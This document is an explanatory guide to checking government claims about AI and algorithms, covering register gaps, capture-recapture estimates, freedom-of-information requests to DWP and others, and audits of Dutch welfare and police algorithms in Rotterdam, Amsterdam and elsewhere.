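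Individual departments can sometimes answer questions that the government as a whole cannot. In November 2026 an MP asked DWP whether it used any open-weight models (ones whose files anyone can download) from developers based in China. Eight days later, in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), the department replied that it did not. To give that answer responsibly, officials would have needed either a list of the models in use or a search of every team. If DWP has such a list, comparing it with the department's ATRS records would be much more informative than any outside estimate. MPs could also get a government-wide count by asking every department how many tools it has in live use and how many of them have a record.

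A single well-documented system can reveal an omission from a register without a count of every system in use. *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (Dagblad010, 5 December 2026), a report originally from the newspaper de Volkskrant, describes an algorithm that the Dutch benefits agency Dienst Toeslagen has used since 2022. It finds parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that the agency can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, most of them found through the algorithm. The Court of Audit criticised the algorithm in May 2025, partly because staff who investigate misuse could read the advisers' notes. A year and a half later, the algorithm was still not in the register. The agency can't have overlooked a system that the national auditor had written about. Registration may have seemed less urgent because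 the algorithm is meant to help people, but the auditors' concern about the notes is a good reason for the public to know about it.

Cases like this prove that a register is incomplete but don't show how many systems it leaves out. Journalists and auditors look for systems that have gone wrong or affect many people, so the systems they find aren't a representative sample of government AI.

### Counting organisations that have published nothing

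In Australia, each agency publishes one statement about its AI instead of an entry for each system, so researchers can count the agencies that haven't published one. Weatherall and colleagues tried this in August 2025, six months after the deadline. They found that the government had published neither a collection of the statements nor a list of the agencies that had to write one, so they had to construct both.

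The researchers started with a list of federal bodies from the information commissioner's office and matched 198 of its 221 distinct entries to websites in the official directory. Some entries weren't organisations, such as one for the Attorney-General as a person. They then ran automated Google searches across government websites. The first attempt produced the text of 29 statements, and a refined version that collected links returned 110 results. After that, they searched each body's own site, first with software and then by hand. Stopping after the first search would have made the gap look far larger than it was.

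The final dataset also contained 110 statements. The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, considered 92 bodies to be bound by it and compliant. The researchers identified another 30 that might be in scope but could not find statements for them. ADM+S, the research centre behind the study, reports in its article *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) that the agency regards those 30 as out of scope. None of the 30 is an omission if the agency is right about all of them, but if it is wrong about all of them, only 92 of 122 bodies, or 75 per cent, had complied. An official list of the bodies bound by the policy would settle this where more searching would not, and the researchers recommend that the agency publish one.

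This method measures something narrower than the Dutch census did. One statement can cover a single chatbot or fifty models, so even an agency that has published every statement it was supposed to may have described only some of its AI.

### Capture-recapture

Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate the size of animal populations that they can't count directly. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If a quarter of the fish in a later catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake.

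The same reasoning works for lists of AI systems. Suppose that a country has *N* systems, that the official register contains *n₁* of them, that somebody else's list contains *n₂*, and that *m* systems are on both. The register's share of all systems is *n₁/N*. Its share of the systems on the other list is *m/n₂*. If the other list is a fair sample of the same systems, and its compilers worked independently, these two shares should be about equal:

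*m / n₂ = n₁ / N*, and therefore *N = n₁ × n₂ / m*.

Das and Guha's study provides numbers to try this on. They assembled 8,368 records covering 72 countries and compared several national registers with international collections, the largest of which was the European Public Sector Tech Watch. To find systems that appeared in both, they matched records by title, organisation, web address, date and the meaning of the description. They found 490 possible pairs across all the countries and confirmed 81 by hand. They did not estimate totals; the last two columns of the table come from applying the formula to their counts.

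| Country | Official register (*n₁*) | Public Sector Tech Watch (*n₂*) | On both (*m*) | Calculated total (*N*) | Calculated number on neither list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | about 242 | about 46 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | about 565 | about 380 |
| UK | 133 | 135 | 6 | about 2,990 | about 2,730 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | about 28,000 | about 26,500 |

The Norwegian result is believable, since it implies that the national register contains about three-quarters of the country's public-sector AI systems. The Dutch result implies that a register of 1,507 systems omits nearly 18 for every one it lists. Some of the gap between the two countries may be real, but most of it probably arises because the Dutch and British data violate the method's assumptions.

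One assumption is that both lists draw on the same set of systems. Das and Guha found that 91 per cent of the Dutch register's records described systems in operation, while 41 per cent of those in Public Sector Tech Watch were pilots. They took only AI projects from Public Sector Tech Watch, but the British and Dutch registers also contain other kinds of algorithm. The Government Digital Service's examples of ATRS records include a supercomputer for weather forecasts and a tool that issues energy rebates automatically, both of which a collection of AI projects might reasonably leave out.

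For example, suppose a country has 200 established tools and 200 pilots. Its register contains half of the tools and no pilots. An international collection contains half of the pilots and only four of the tools, two of which are also in the register. The formula gives 100 × 104 / 2, or 5,200 systems, although there are only 400. The lists overlap very little because their compilers were looking for different things, and dividing by such a small overlap makes the estimate far too high, even though neither list contains a mistake.

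Missed matches have the same effect. A system may appear under its project name in one list and its supplier's product name in the other, or as one entry in one list and three in the other. Das and Guha also had to translate many records into English, which probably made some names harder to match. They describe their overlaps as "verified, not exhaustive", and they had no complete list to check against, so they could not measure how many matches they had missed. In Norway, one more match would lower the calculated total from 242 to 237. In the UK, one more match would lower the total by more than 400, and six would halve it.

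Having so few matches also leaves the estimate heavily exposed to chance. Even if every assumption held, the 95 per cent range for the British total would run from roughly 1,400 to 8,000. Das and Guha also compared the ATRS with a smaller international collection that had only three British records, none of which matched, so the formula would divide by zero. Statisticians often avoid this by adding one to the size of each list and to the number of matches, then subtracting one from the result. This gives 535 systems using the small collection and about 2,600 using the large one. Three records are far too few for a serious estimate, but the difference shows how much the result can depend on the choice of second list.

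The method also assumes that being on one list makes a system neither more nor less likely to be on the other. But a department that is proud of a project may send it to both, or the compilers of one list may copy from the other. That produces too many matches and an estimate that is too low. If officials who have filled in one form see no reason to fill in another, there are too few matches and the estimate is too high. In Norway, 69 per cent of the shared records in the European collection were pilots, against 35 per cent of its other Norwegian records. This is some evidence that pilots, which seem to have been more likely than other systems to end up on both lists, made the figure of 242 too low. The figure also can't include systems that had no chance of appearing on either list, such as secret ones.

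Das and Guha argue that low overlap may reflect different definitions or institutional reach, and that neither list should be treated as the truth by default. This seems right for the UK and the Netherlands. The small overlaps are good evidence that each list omits many systems the other includes, but very weak evidence about how many systems are missing from both.

A better attempt would start with a narrower question, such as how many scoring models a particular ministry had in use on a given date. The checker would choose two lists with different origins and remove entries outside that question before matching them. For Britain, one list could be the independent register kept by the Public Law Project, as long as its entries didn't come from the ATRS. A third list would help test whether the first two are independent. If the first two overlap much more among systems on the third list than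 among systems missing from it, some systems are probably easier for everyone to find, and the simple formula will underestimate the total.

The unmatched records are useful even without an estimate. Public Sector Tech Watch has 129 British records for which Das and Guha confirmed no ATRS counterpart. A checker could set aside the pilots that ended, the projects of councils that have no duty to publish, and the tools that the ATRS lists under another name. The checker could then ask the named organisation responsible for each remaining system why it had published no ATRS record.

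## Requesting the records behind an AI system

A public body that hasn't published a register entry for an AI system will usually have other records of it, because somebody had to buy the system, assess its risks and tell staff how to use it. Outsiders can ask for those records with a freedom of information (FOI) request. Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives public authorities 20 working days to say whether they hold the information and to supply it, unless an exemption applies. The Act doesn't cover private companies, so it is little help in checking a company's AI system unless a public body uses that system.

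Much of what outsiders know about the British government's AI came from freedom of information (FOI) requests. When the Public Law Project (2023) launched its independent register with 41 tools, it noted that the official Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard explained only six tools in current use. By August 2024 the charity's register listed 55. *Updated PLP resource on government's use of automatic decision making* (Stuart) repeats the charity's figure that 46 of these (83.6 per cent) were "only uncovered or more fully understood" through FOI requests. The figure combines tools that the requests uncovered with tools that they only helped explain, so it doesn't show how many would have stayed secret. The charity also investigates by FOI, so it will tend to list the tools that FOI reveals. Even after these requests, it rated 38 of the 55 as having low transparency and only one as having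 high.

Requesters rarely get everything they ask for. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) studied 51 requests about DWP's fraud detection made through WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that publishes requests and the replies. DWP answered seven in full and 24 in part, refused 16, and said it didn't hold the information for the other four. The requests still produced 44 internal documents.

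### Finding traces of the system

Officials can only search for what a requester describes, so it helps to learn what the organisation calls the system before sending a request. Currie and Spring found that requests typically came after DWP mentioned a new tool in a public document, sometimes in a single sentence. DWP's annual report and accounts prompted more requests than any other kind of document.

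Contract and tender notices are often more specific. One showed that Kainos Software had developed DWP's Common Risk Engine for £3.3 million. The engine scores claims for referral to counter-fraud staff. In February 2023 somebody asked DWP about the engine by name. After a complaint to the regulator, DWP released a risk assessment that mentioned two more data services, and someone could then request records about each of them.

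Spending data can show whether an organisation still pays a supplier, and job adverts may name a system or the team that runs it. Requests can also cite ministers' answers in parliament. In October 2023 a minister told parliament that DWP always had appropriate safeguards for its use of data. The same month, a requester cited that exchange and asked for the documents on safeguards for using AI to detect fraud. DWP replied that the information was already public, but after another complaint it released five impact assessments, four of them about newer models.

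Earlier releases are also worth searching. DWP has released its impact assessment for the Universal Credit Advances model at least three times, and it blacked out much less of the third version than of the first. But a new request may not produce a fuller copy. Big Brother Watch reports that DWP now withholds some details it used to disclose, and has treated even the programming language as too sensitive to publish.

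### Naming the documents

Currie and Spring found that requests for specific documents worked better than general questions about how DWP used data. One reason is that the law covers recorded information a body already holds, so officials don't have to write an explanation. They may have to compile a figure, though, if existing records make that easy.

In *Lotz v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), a general request missed records that more precise questions later uncovered. Mr Lotz had asked DWP for the "mechanism/formula" it used to decide when to move each person from older benefits to Universal Credit. DWP sent him links to published material, then some information from the tax authority, HMRC, and maintained that it held nothing more. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates FOI, accepted this. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO's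 decisions, put more precise questions to DWP and found that three teams held relevant records, including more than 100 tickets in a system for tracking software changes.

Lotz still didn't get them, because a central government body can refuse a request that would cost more than £600, or 24 hours of work at the official rate of £25 an hour. DWP had already spent about 26 hours on the tribunal's questions and estimated that it would need another 70 to extract the code and make it usable. Lotz thought the estimate was inflated, but the tribunal found that even a fraction of it would exceed the limit.

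However, DWP needed only four and a half hours to find and review the three documents most likely to contain the answer. A request for those three documents would probably have been cheap enough, but Lotz had no way of knowing what they were called. This is the best reason to spend time searching for traces.

Asking about every system at once is riskier still. The Scottish Government (2026) published its reply to a request for a list of all its AI systems, along with the contracts, three years of spending, the policies and the evaluations. It refused most of the request on cost grounds because the information was spread across departments, and suggested asking about one business area or sending each question separately. The refusal did show that in October 2025 the government had no central record from which it could list its AI systems.

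Many people now draft requests with AI, which tends to make this problem worse. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says these requests are often long, repetitive and broader than the requester needs. It says officials must help people narrow a request that is too expensive to answer, but may consider refusing repeated requests for similar information or large numbers of related requests from a campaign. Anyone planning to send the same letter to 200 agencies should keep it short.

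The best document to ask for depends on the claim.

| Claim | Record to name | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The contract and the latest invoice | An end date; payments that have stopped |
| Role | The data protection impact assessment; instructions to staff | What happens to a case before a person opens it |
| Performance | The latest monitoring report | The comparison group, the raw counts and the definition of a correct result |
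| Safeguard | The equality or fairness analysis | Which groups the analysts tested, and the results for each |
| Identity | The change log or the approval for the latest release | The version in use and the date of the last retraining |

A data protection impact assessment is usually the best record to request first. It has to describe what an organisation does with people's data, the risks to those people and the measures against those risks. In a different case, DWP told the tribunal that its assessments also covered the techniques used, the business process and how staff interpret the model.

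### A model request

To test the earlier example, in which a tool "helps caseworkers spot fraud" and a human always makes the final decision, a checker could write:

> Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, please send me these records about [name of tool], which you described in [document and date] as helping caseworkers to spot fraud:
>
> 1. its latest data protection impact assessment;
> 2. the instructions caseworkers had in October 2026 for handling a flagged case;
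> 3. the latest report comparing flagged cases with randomly chosen cases, and the version of the tool it covers;
> 4. for October 2026, the number of cases the tool flagged, the number of those that staff then cleared, and the number in which a payment went on hold before a member of staff opened the case.
>
> I am not asking for code, scoring rules or thresholds. If you withhold part of a document, please send the rest and tell me which exemption covers each withheld part. If you do not hold some of these records, please say which. If the request would exceed the cost limit, please advise me under section 16 of the Act on how to narrow it.

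The comparison report matters most for checking the claim that the tool "helps" caseworkers find fraud. Without one, the agency may still be right that they find more fraud with the tool, but it probably has little evidence. The October figures give a rough override rate and show whether the tool affects anyone before a person acts. The request is for totals because officials can take these from a case system without making judgements, provided the system logs them.

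A checker who gives up the code and the thresholds loses useful information but can still test most of the statement. Those are also the details an agency can most easily justify withholding, because fraudsters could use them.

### Appealing a refusal

A requester who is refused can ask the same body for an internal review, then complain to the ICO, then appeal to the tribunal. In four of the cases that Currie and Spring studied, DWP released documents only after a complaint to the ICO. Other people had asked for some of the same documents, accepted a refusal and received nothing. DWP keeps no register of what it has disclosed, which may partly explain the inconsistency.

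The ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) illustrates the first two stages. In January 2025 somebody asked DWP for a list of the AI tools it planned to put on the ATRS. DWP had a list but refused to release it, citing the exemption for information that a body intends to publish later, and confirmed the refusal after an internal review. It argued that it first had to check each record carefully. The ICO replied that the requester wanted only the names. Some of the tools were already in use, and DWP had no date for publishing the remaining records. The ICO thought an indefinite wait was unfair and in September, almost eight months after the request, ordered DWP to disclose the list within 30 days.

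A list like this is useful for checking a register because it gives the department's own count of the tools that should have a record. Outsiders otherwise have to estimate that number.

Some bodies refuse even to say whether they hold the information requested. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025) recounts how Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in tax relief for research and development, asked HMRC about its use of large language models in checking claims for that relief. HMRC confirmed that it held relevant information but withheld it, arguing that disclosure would harm tax collection. When Elsbury went to the ICO, HMRC said that it should have neither confirmed nor denied holding any.

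The ICO sided with HMRC, but the First-tier Tribunal overturned that decision in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025) and gave HMRC 35 working days to comply. According to ACCA's *Landmark ruling goes against HMRC*, the tribunal compared HMRC's reversal to forcing a genie back into its bottle and criticised the ICO for relying on "unsubstantiated and unevidenced" risks of fraud.

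The law enforcement exemption is harder to overcome when the dispute is about the contents of a document. It was DWP's most common ground for refusing the requests in Currie and Spring's study. Jake Hurfurt, head of research at Big Brother Watch, asked DWP in April 2022 for its impact assessments on profiling and machine learning in fraud detection. DWP refused, then released redacted copies ten months later during the ICO's investigation. It released more during the tribunal hearing in May 2024, after separating the risks to claimants' data from the risks to its own security. The First-tier Tribunal dismissed his appeal in March 2026, nearly four years after the request (*Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor*, 2026).

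The tribunal accepted that criminals could piece together small details, so even a team's name or an assessment's date might help them. DWP gave two examples of large benefit frauds, but the tribunal noted that nothing suggested the criminals in either case had used knowledge of how DWP processed data. The tribunal also heard evidence in private, which outsiders can't weigh. It concluded that most of the remaining redactions had nothing to do with AI or bias, so lifting them would add little to public understanding. Hurfurt lost the appeal, but by then he had much of what he wanted, including most of the assessment that covers the Advances model.

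DWP also cited national security in two of the cases in Currie and Spring's study, when it declined to say more about its fraud analytics. It refused requests about the Advances model partly on the grounds of commercial interests, although it told another requester that only its own staff had developed and maintained the model. Anyone refused on commercial grounds should ask whose interests are at stake. Here they may be those of Kainos, which developed the Common Risk Engine, but the redactions obscure how the engine and the model are connected.

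Sometimes the main obstacle is delay. In the Netherlands, public bodies have four weeks to answer a request for records. When Bits of Freedom asked the ten largest municipalities for documents on algorithms, only Nijmegen met that deadline, according to the group's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities*. Amsterdam, Utrecht and Groningen supplied theirs late. Amsterdam's algorithm register evidently didn't guarantee that the documents behind it were easy to find.

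### Comparing the records with the public statement

DWP completed a fairness analysis of the Advances model in February 2024. It was the first study of the model's results in live use that DWP released. After completing it, DWP refused at least two requests for a fairness or equality analysis. The department did not publish the results at the time, but wrote in its annual report for 2023–24 that they "do not present any immediate concerns", as the Public Law Project noted in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*.

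In August 2024 a requester on WhatDoTheyKnow asked DWP for several named documents, including its AI strategy, AI inventory and fairness assessment. DWP withheld most of them on the grounds that it intended to publish them later, but it released the 11-page fairness analysis with redactions. Computer Weekly reported that DWP released the analysis to the Public Law Project, while Currie and Spring trace the release to the WhatDoTheyKnow request. Currie and Spring leave out requesters' names, so both accounts may well describe the same request.

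DWP's analysts found disparities for every characteristic they tested, both in whom the model referred and in what happened afterwards. They wrote that these disparities raised no immediate concerns of discrimination. The annual report was accurate about their conclusion but left out the findings that would have made readers question it.

The analysts did not test the model's fairness by race, sex, sexual orientation or religion, but they had no immediate concerns about these either, because the same safeguards applied to everyone. The main safeguard was that a human always makes the decision. The claim that the model was fair therefore depended heavily on human review working, and the analysis did not discuss whether staff might defer to the computer.

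The redactions hid which age groups the model was more likely to flag wrongly and how it treated different nationalities. Officials said this was to stop people gaming the system. In December 2024, shortly after the press reported the analysis, an MP asked for the equality assessment done before the model's launch. In an answer recorded by UK Parliament, a minister refused, saying publication would "undermine the effectiveness of the model".

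Seven months later, in its 2025 assessment, DWP published figures for each age group. People aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, and flags on them were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be flagged as UK nationals, but flags on the two groups were correct about equally often. The two documents may have differed in detail, but since DWP was willing to publish figures like these in 2025, its 2024 redactions probably went further than fraud prevention required.

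The FOI release probably helped bring about that change. The Public Law Project used the findings in evidence to parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning. DWP then promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

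DWP also changed what it counted as a protected characteristic between the two analyses. In 2024 it included disability, marital status and nationality. In 2025 it still had results for reported illness, couples and nationality, but wrote that none of these measured a protected characteristic in law. The 2025 reading may well be more careful, but somebody who searched the new document for disparities in "protected characteristics" would find only age.

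Internal records can also help a checker judge the scale of a published number. The released impact assessment for the Advances model includes an estimate that suspected fraud on advances had reached between £98 million and £147 million by the end of 2019. DWP later reported direct savings of under £5 million to MPs. The figures cover different periods, and DWP credits its other controls with preventing much more fraud, but a checker who has both figures can ask how much of the fall in fraud is due to the model.

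### Missing and unreliable records

A reply of "not held" can mean that nobody made the record, that officials searched in the wrong place or that they read the request narrowly. In December 2023 a requester asked for the data protection and equality assessments of DWP's four newer fraud models. DWP replied that the exercise had "not commenced", although it had given another requester a redacted data protection assessment for one of the models in February 2023. It may have meant only the equality assessments. Such an answer is much harder to give when a follow-up request quotes the reference number of a known document.

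When a record really doesn't exist, its absence can be informative. The person who asked for DWP's planned ATRS entries also asked for its publication timetable and any assessment of why it had not complied with the standard. DWP had neither. Another requester asked how long a caseworker must spend reviewing a claim flagged by the Common Risk Engine and learned that there was no set time. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports, based on an FOI response, that the Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. The ministry has no central record of where staff have used AI, so it could not point to one if it claimed that they always checked this information.

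A released document may still be wrong. When Lotz complained that DWP's information was incorrect, the ICO told him that it had no power to decide whether it was true, because the law gives access to the information a body holds, whether or not it is accurate. In Hurfurt's case, the tribunal read DWP's impact assessments in full and found that they described risk poorly and mixed up risks to people's data with risks to DWP's systems. Bits of Freedom found that Dutch municipalities often said algorithms used mainly for enforcement were also meant to support residents, but did little to provide that support.

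All these records are the agency's own account. Instructions to review every flagged case show what managers wanted, and a monitoring report covers only what analysts chose to measure. A checker needs the case logs, the data or access to the system itself to find out what the system and its users did.

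## Auditing a system with access to its code, data and files

The claims an auditor can settle about an AI system depend heavily on what the organisation shares. One organisation that reports an audit may have shown the auditor a folder of policies, while another may have handed over the model and a log of every decision.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | Claims it can help settle |
|---|---|---|
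| Documents | What the organisation bought, approved and told staff to do | Existence; whether a safeguard exists on paper |
| Source code | The inputs, the rules, and any point where the software acts without waiting for a person | Role |
| Trained model | How a score changes when one input changes | Safeguard claims, such as "gender makes no difference" |
| Training data | Whom the model learned from, and who is missing | Performance and safeguard, in part |
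| Decision logs | What happened in each case, when, and under which version | Role, performance and, if the log records versions, identity |
| Staff interviews | How people say they use the system, and where they depart from instructions | None alone, but they show where to look |

When programmers write a system's rules by hand, the code contains the whole system. In machine learning, the code trains the model, but the patterns that produce a score are in the resulting model file. An auditor who has only the code can see that a model uses age but not whether being young raises the score. To check claims about performance, the auditor also needs outcomes for the flagged cases and for a random comparison group. To settle a claim about which system is in use, the auditor needs proof that the audited copy is the one running.

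### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit wrote its framework for auditing algorithms before it began auditing them. The framework, set out in *Understanding algorithms* (2021), covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, general IT controls (such as access rights and backups) and ethics. According to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, the Court also published it as a spreadsheet of questions, so others can reuse it.

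A year later, the Netherlands Court of Audit (2022) applied the framework to nine algorithms at nine organisations. It chose algorithms in current use that had a large effect on people or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use. It also wanted a mix of policy fields and of simple and complex technology. Because the Court chose high-risk algorithms, its results don't show how common failures are across government.

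The Netherlands Court of Audit found that three of the nine algorithms it examined met all the basic requirements. These were the ones used to decide whether drivers are medically fit, to match traffic fines to vehicle registrations and to check benefit payments. The other six failed at least one requirement. The police did not check for bias in their Criminality Anticipation System, which forecasts where and when incidents are likely. The migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The organisations handling pandemic support for businesses, housing benefit and state pensions had weaknesses in their IT controls. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

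An organisation failed this audit when it could not show that it was controlling a risk. The identity office, for example, had no independent way to verify that its software judged passport photographs correctly. That could lead to discrimination, but it isn't evidence that the software had treated anyone unfairly. This kind of audit is good at settling claims about safeguards but much weaker at settling claims about how well a system performs.

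The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The Court found the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying, because they seemed to conflict with her intentions.

In May 2026 the Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) reported on a different police algorithm, iTrechter, in its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)*. iTrechter compares data from number-plate cameras and other sensors with profiles of criminal behaviour, and officers then decide which hits to follow up. The auditors tested 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them fully or partly. A public prosecutor must approve each profile, and the police may not use one for longer than a year. But the police had never carried out the data protection assessment that the law requires. They also did not monitor what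 the hits led to, so it is impossible to say how many hits officers followed up or how often they found anything.

When MPs asked about bias, the Court replied in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) that the police justified the characteristics they used with objective information, which reduced the risk of direct discrimination. The police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, in which a profile relies on neutral behaviour that is more common in one group. For about half the profiles examined, they had not explicitly explained why they needed the personal data.

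The Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) reports in *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026) that customs officials use thousands of simple risk profiles to choose shipments for inspection. Hundreds of these concern strategic goods, meaning military goods and civilian products with military uses. Officials publicly present these profiles as one algorithm, so a count of published algorithms can greatly understate how many separate sets of rules are in use.

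Some of the profiles the auditors examined produced one hit or none in 2024. Another was set up wrongly, and its only valid hit led to no findings. A further profile had 31 hits, some of which customs said were justified. The department's procedure required staff to evaluate profiles by what inspectors found, but the evaluations the auditors saw mainly counted hits and inspections. The Court concluded that customs could not show how effective the algorithm was. Even a national auditor can't tell whether a performance claim is true if nobody has linked the system's output to the results.

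### Rotterdam: running the model again

In Rotterdam, journalists obtained enough material to run a welfare fraud model themselves. The city had used the model, built with the consultancy Accenture, from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by risk. In an average year, it investigated roughly the 1,000 highest-scoring people, sometimes by visiting their homes. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published its findings with Wired in March 2023. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes their methods.

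The journalists had sent information requests to governments across Europe. Rotterdam first released the source code for training the model, a list of variables, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. After months of negotiation, it also released the trained model. It refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each variable instead. The charts were in a web file, and the journalists found the real records, without names or postcodes, in its source code. The city said this should not have happened and asked them to delete the data. After taking legal advice, the journalists decided to keep the records for the analysis and delete them after publication.

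The model consists of 500 decision trees. Each one sorts people with up to nine questions, such as whether a person is a woman, and each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Together they produce a score between 0 and 1. The model's 315 variables include age, gender, Dutch language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the training data, one with everyone set to male and the other with everyone set to female. They left the other 314 variables alone. They then ran both copies through the model and counted the people who scored above a high-risk threshold, the cutoff for the top 10 per cent of scores in the original data. The model flagged people in the female copy 1.25 times as often as in the male copy. Since only gender differed between the copies, the model must have been using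 it to score risk.

A simple comparison of the real men and women would have understated the effect of gender. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, compared with almost 0.02 in the experiment, because other differences between the groups partly hid the effect. For parents, a simple comparison would have overstated the effect of having children. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common among the high scorers as in the data overall, but when the journalists gave everyone one child, the figure was only 1.09. Much of the parents' extra risk therefore came from variables associated with having children, such as past relationships.

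Language, a close proxy for ethnic background, had a larger effect. When the journalists changed all the variables for Dutch proficiency together, the model flagged people with poor Dutch about 2.2 times as often as proficient speakers. Some of the invented people were unrealistic, such as those over 60 with a young child, but a second run on synthetic data mostly gave similar results.

The experiment shows how the model used these characteristics, but not whether it was wrong about women more often than about men, because the city withheld the records of who had actually broken the rules. One likely source of error was the shortage of young people in the training data. Age was the most important variable, but the data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880.

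The city evaluated the model and found it 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. In a random sample, about 21 per cent of recipients had broken some rule, so if "accurate" refers to the share of correct flags, around 32 per cent of the model's flags would have been correct. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance data for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her description is harsher than the city's figure, but even that figure would mean that about two-thirds of the people flagged had broken no rule.

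Rotterdam had paused the model in 2021. According to a Wired article republished by the Pulitzer Center, a journalism funder, government-backed auditors had found that people couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of its data could bias its results. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own assessments had found bias too, which it could not remove despite changing the variables four times. It accepted the journalists' overall findings. But the code contained a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often, and the city confirmed that it had not used the script. Both statements can be true if officials tested for bias in some other way, so the next step would be to request those tests.

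### Amsterdam: opening a model before the results were in

Amsterdam gave outsiders access while it was still developing its model, Smart Check. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city complied immediately. Smart Check was meant to take over caseworkers' first screening of welfare applications and pass suspicious ones to an investigator. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and have more of them find real problems.

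The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review, describes the design of the city's welfare model. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of algorithm whose scores people can trace to individual inputs. The model used 15 variables, including assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode.

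Leaving these out did not make the model fair. The city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff investigate the flagged ones again, with no consequences for the applicants. The figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the original model show why "fair" needs a definition before anyone can test it.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
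| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on every measure except the share of flags that were wrong, which was higher for Dutch applicants. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The error rate among a group's flags is the share of the group wrongly flagged divided by the share flagged (13.7 / 34.6 = 39.6 per cent for Dutch applicants). Two groups with the same share wrongly flagged will therefore have different error rates among flags unless the model flags both groups equally often. A city and a critic could disagree about whether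 such a model is fair and both be telling the truth, because they are using different measures.

On Amsterdam's chosen measure, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The city had also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, and they tended to wrongly flag more women and Dutch nationals.

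To correct the model, the city changed how much each past application counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the rest. It did the opposite among applications that had not deserved investigation. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But Lighthouse Reports found that the change had worsened the model's existing bias against full-time parents, which the city had not checked for.

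The city then tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications in mid-2023. The model flagged more people than the old process and was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It also wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Some of this reversal may be due to chance, because there were so few applications. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the new bias.

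Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023, although the project manager wanted perhaps another year of testing. Stopping was reasonable given the results, but it returned applicants to a process the city had found to be biased.

Amsterdam's public description of Smart Check is out of date. The city last edited the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry in September 2025, and the entry gives Smart Check's status as "Out of use". It still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that the model picks out applications for investigation "better than a staff member". Those claims match the results of tests before the pilot, but the entry doesn't mention that the pilot contradicted them.

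### How an inside audit can mislead

Amsterdam paid the consulting firm Deloitte €35,000 for its work on Smart Check, and Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member group that included benefit recipients, told the city to abandon it. The fee may not have influenced Deloitte, since the public bodies the city consulted also approved the project. But a firm that hopes for more work has a reason to soften its criticism, and a client can often decide what the firm examines and whether anyone else sees the result. Readers of a commissioned audit should find out who chose the auditor, who set the questions, and whether the auditor could publish without permission. The Court of Audit, by contrast, chose the nine algorithms it audited and published the failures.

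Even an independent audit may cover less than its title suggests. Several police teams use iTrechter, but the Court examined only one, which works on main transport routes. The Court told MPs that it had not examined whether the number-plate cameras complied with privacy law. It found that the police control many risks well, but that finding applies only within those limits, and a police spokesperson could easily quote it without mentioning them.

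The audited copy may also be an old one. An organisation may find it much easier to give auditors access to a system it has already abandoned. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and the journalists examined the version from 2020 and 2021. They compared its variables with those of the 2017–18 model and found that 70 per cent were the same. The city declined to share details of the replacement it was developing, so they could not test it.

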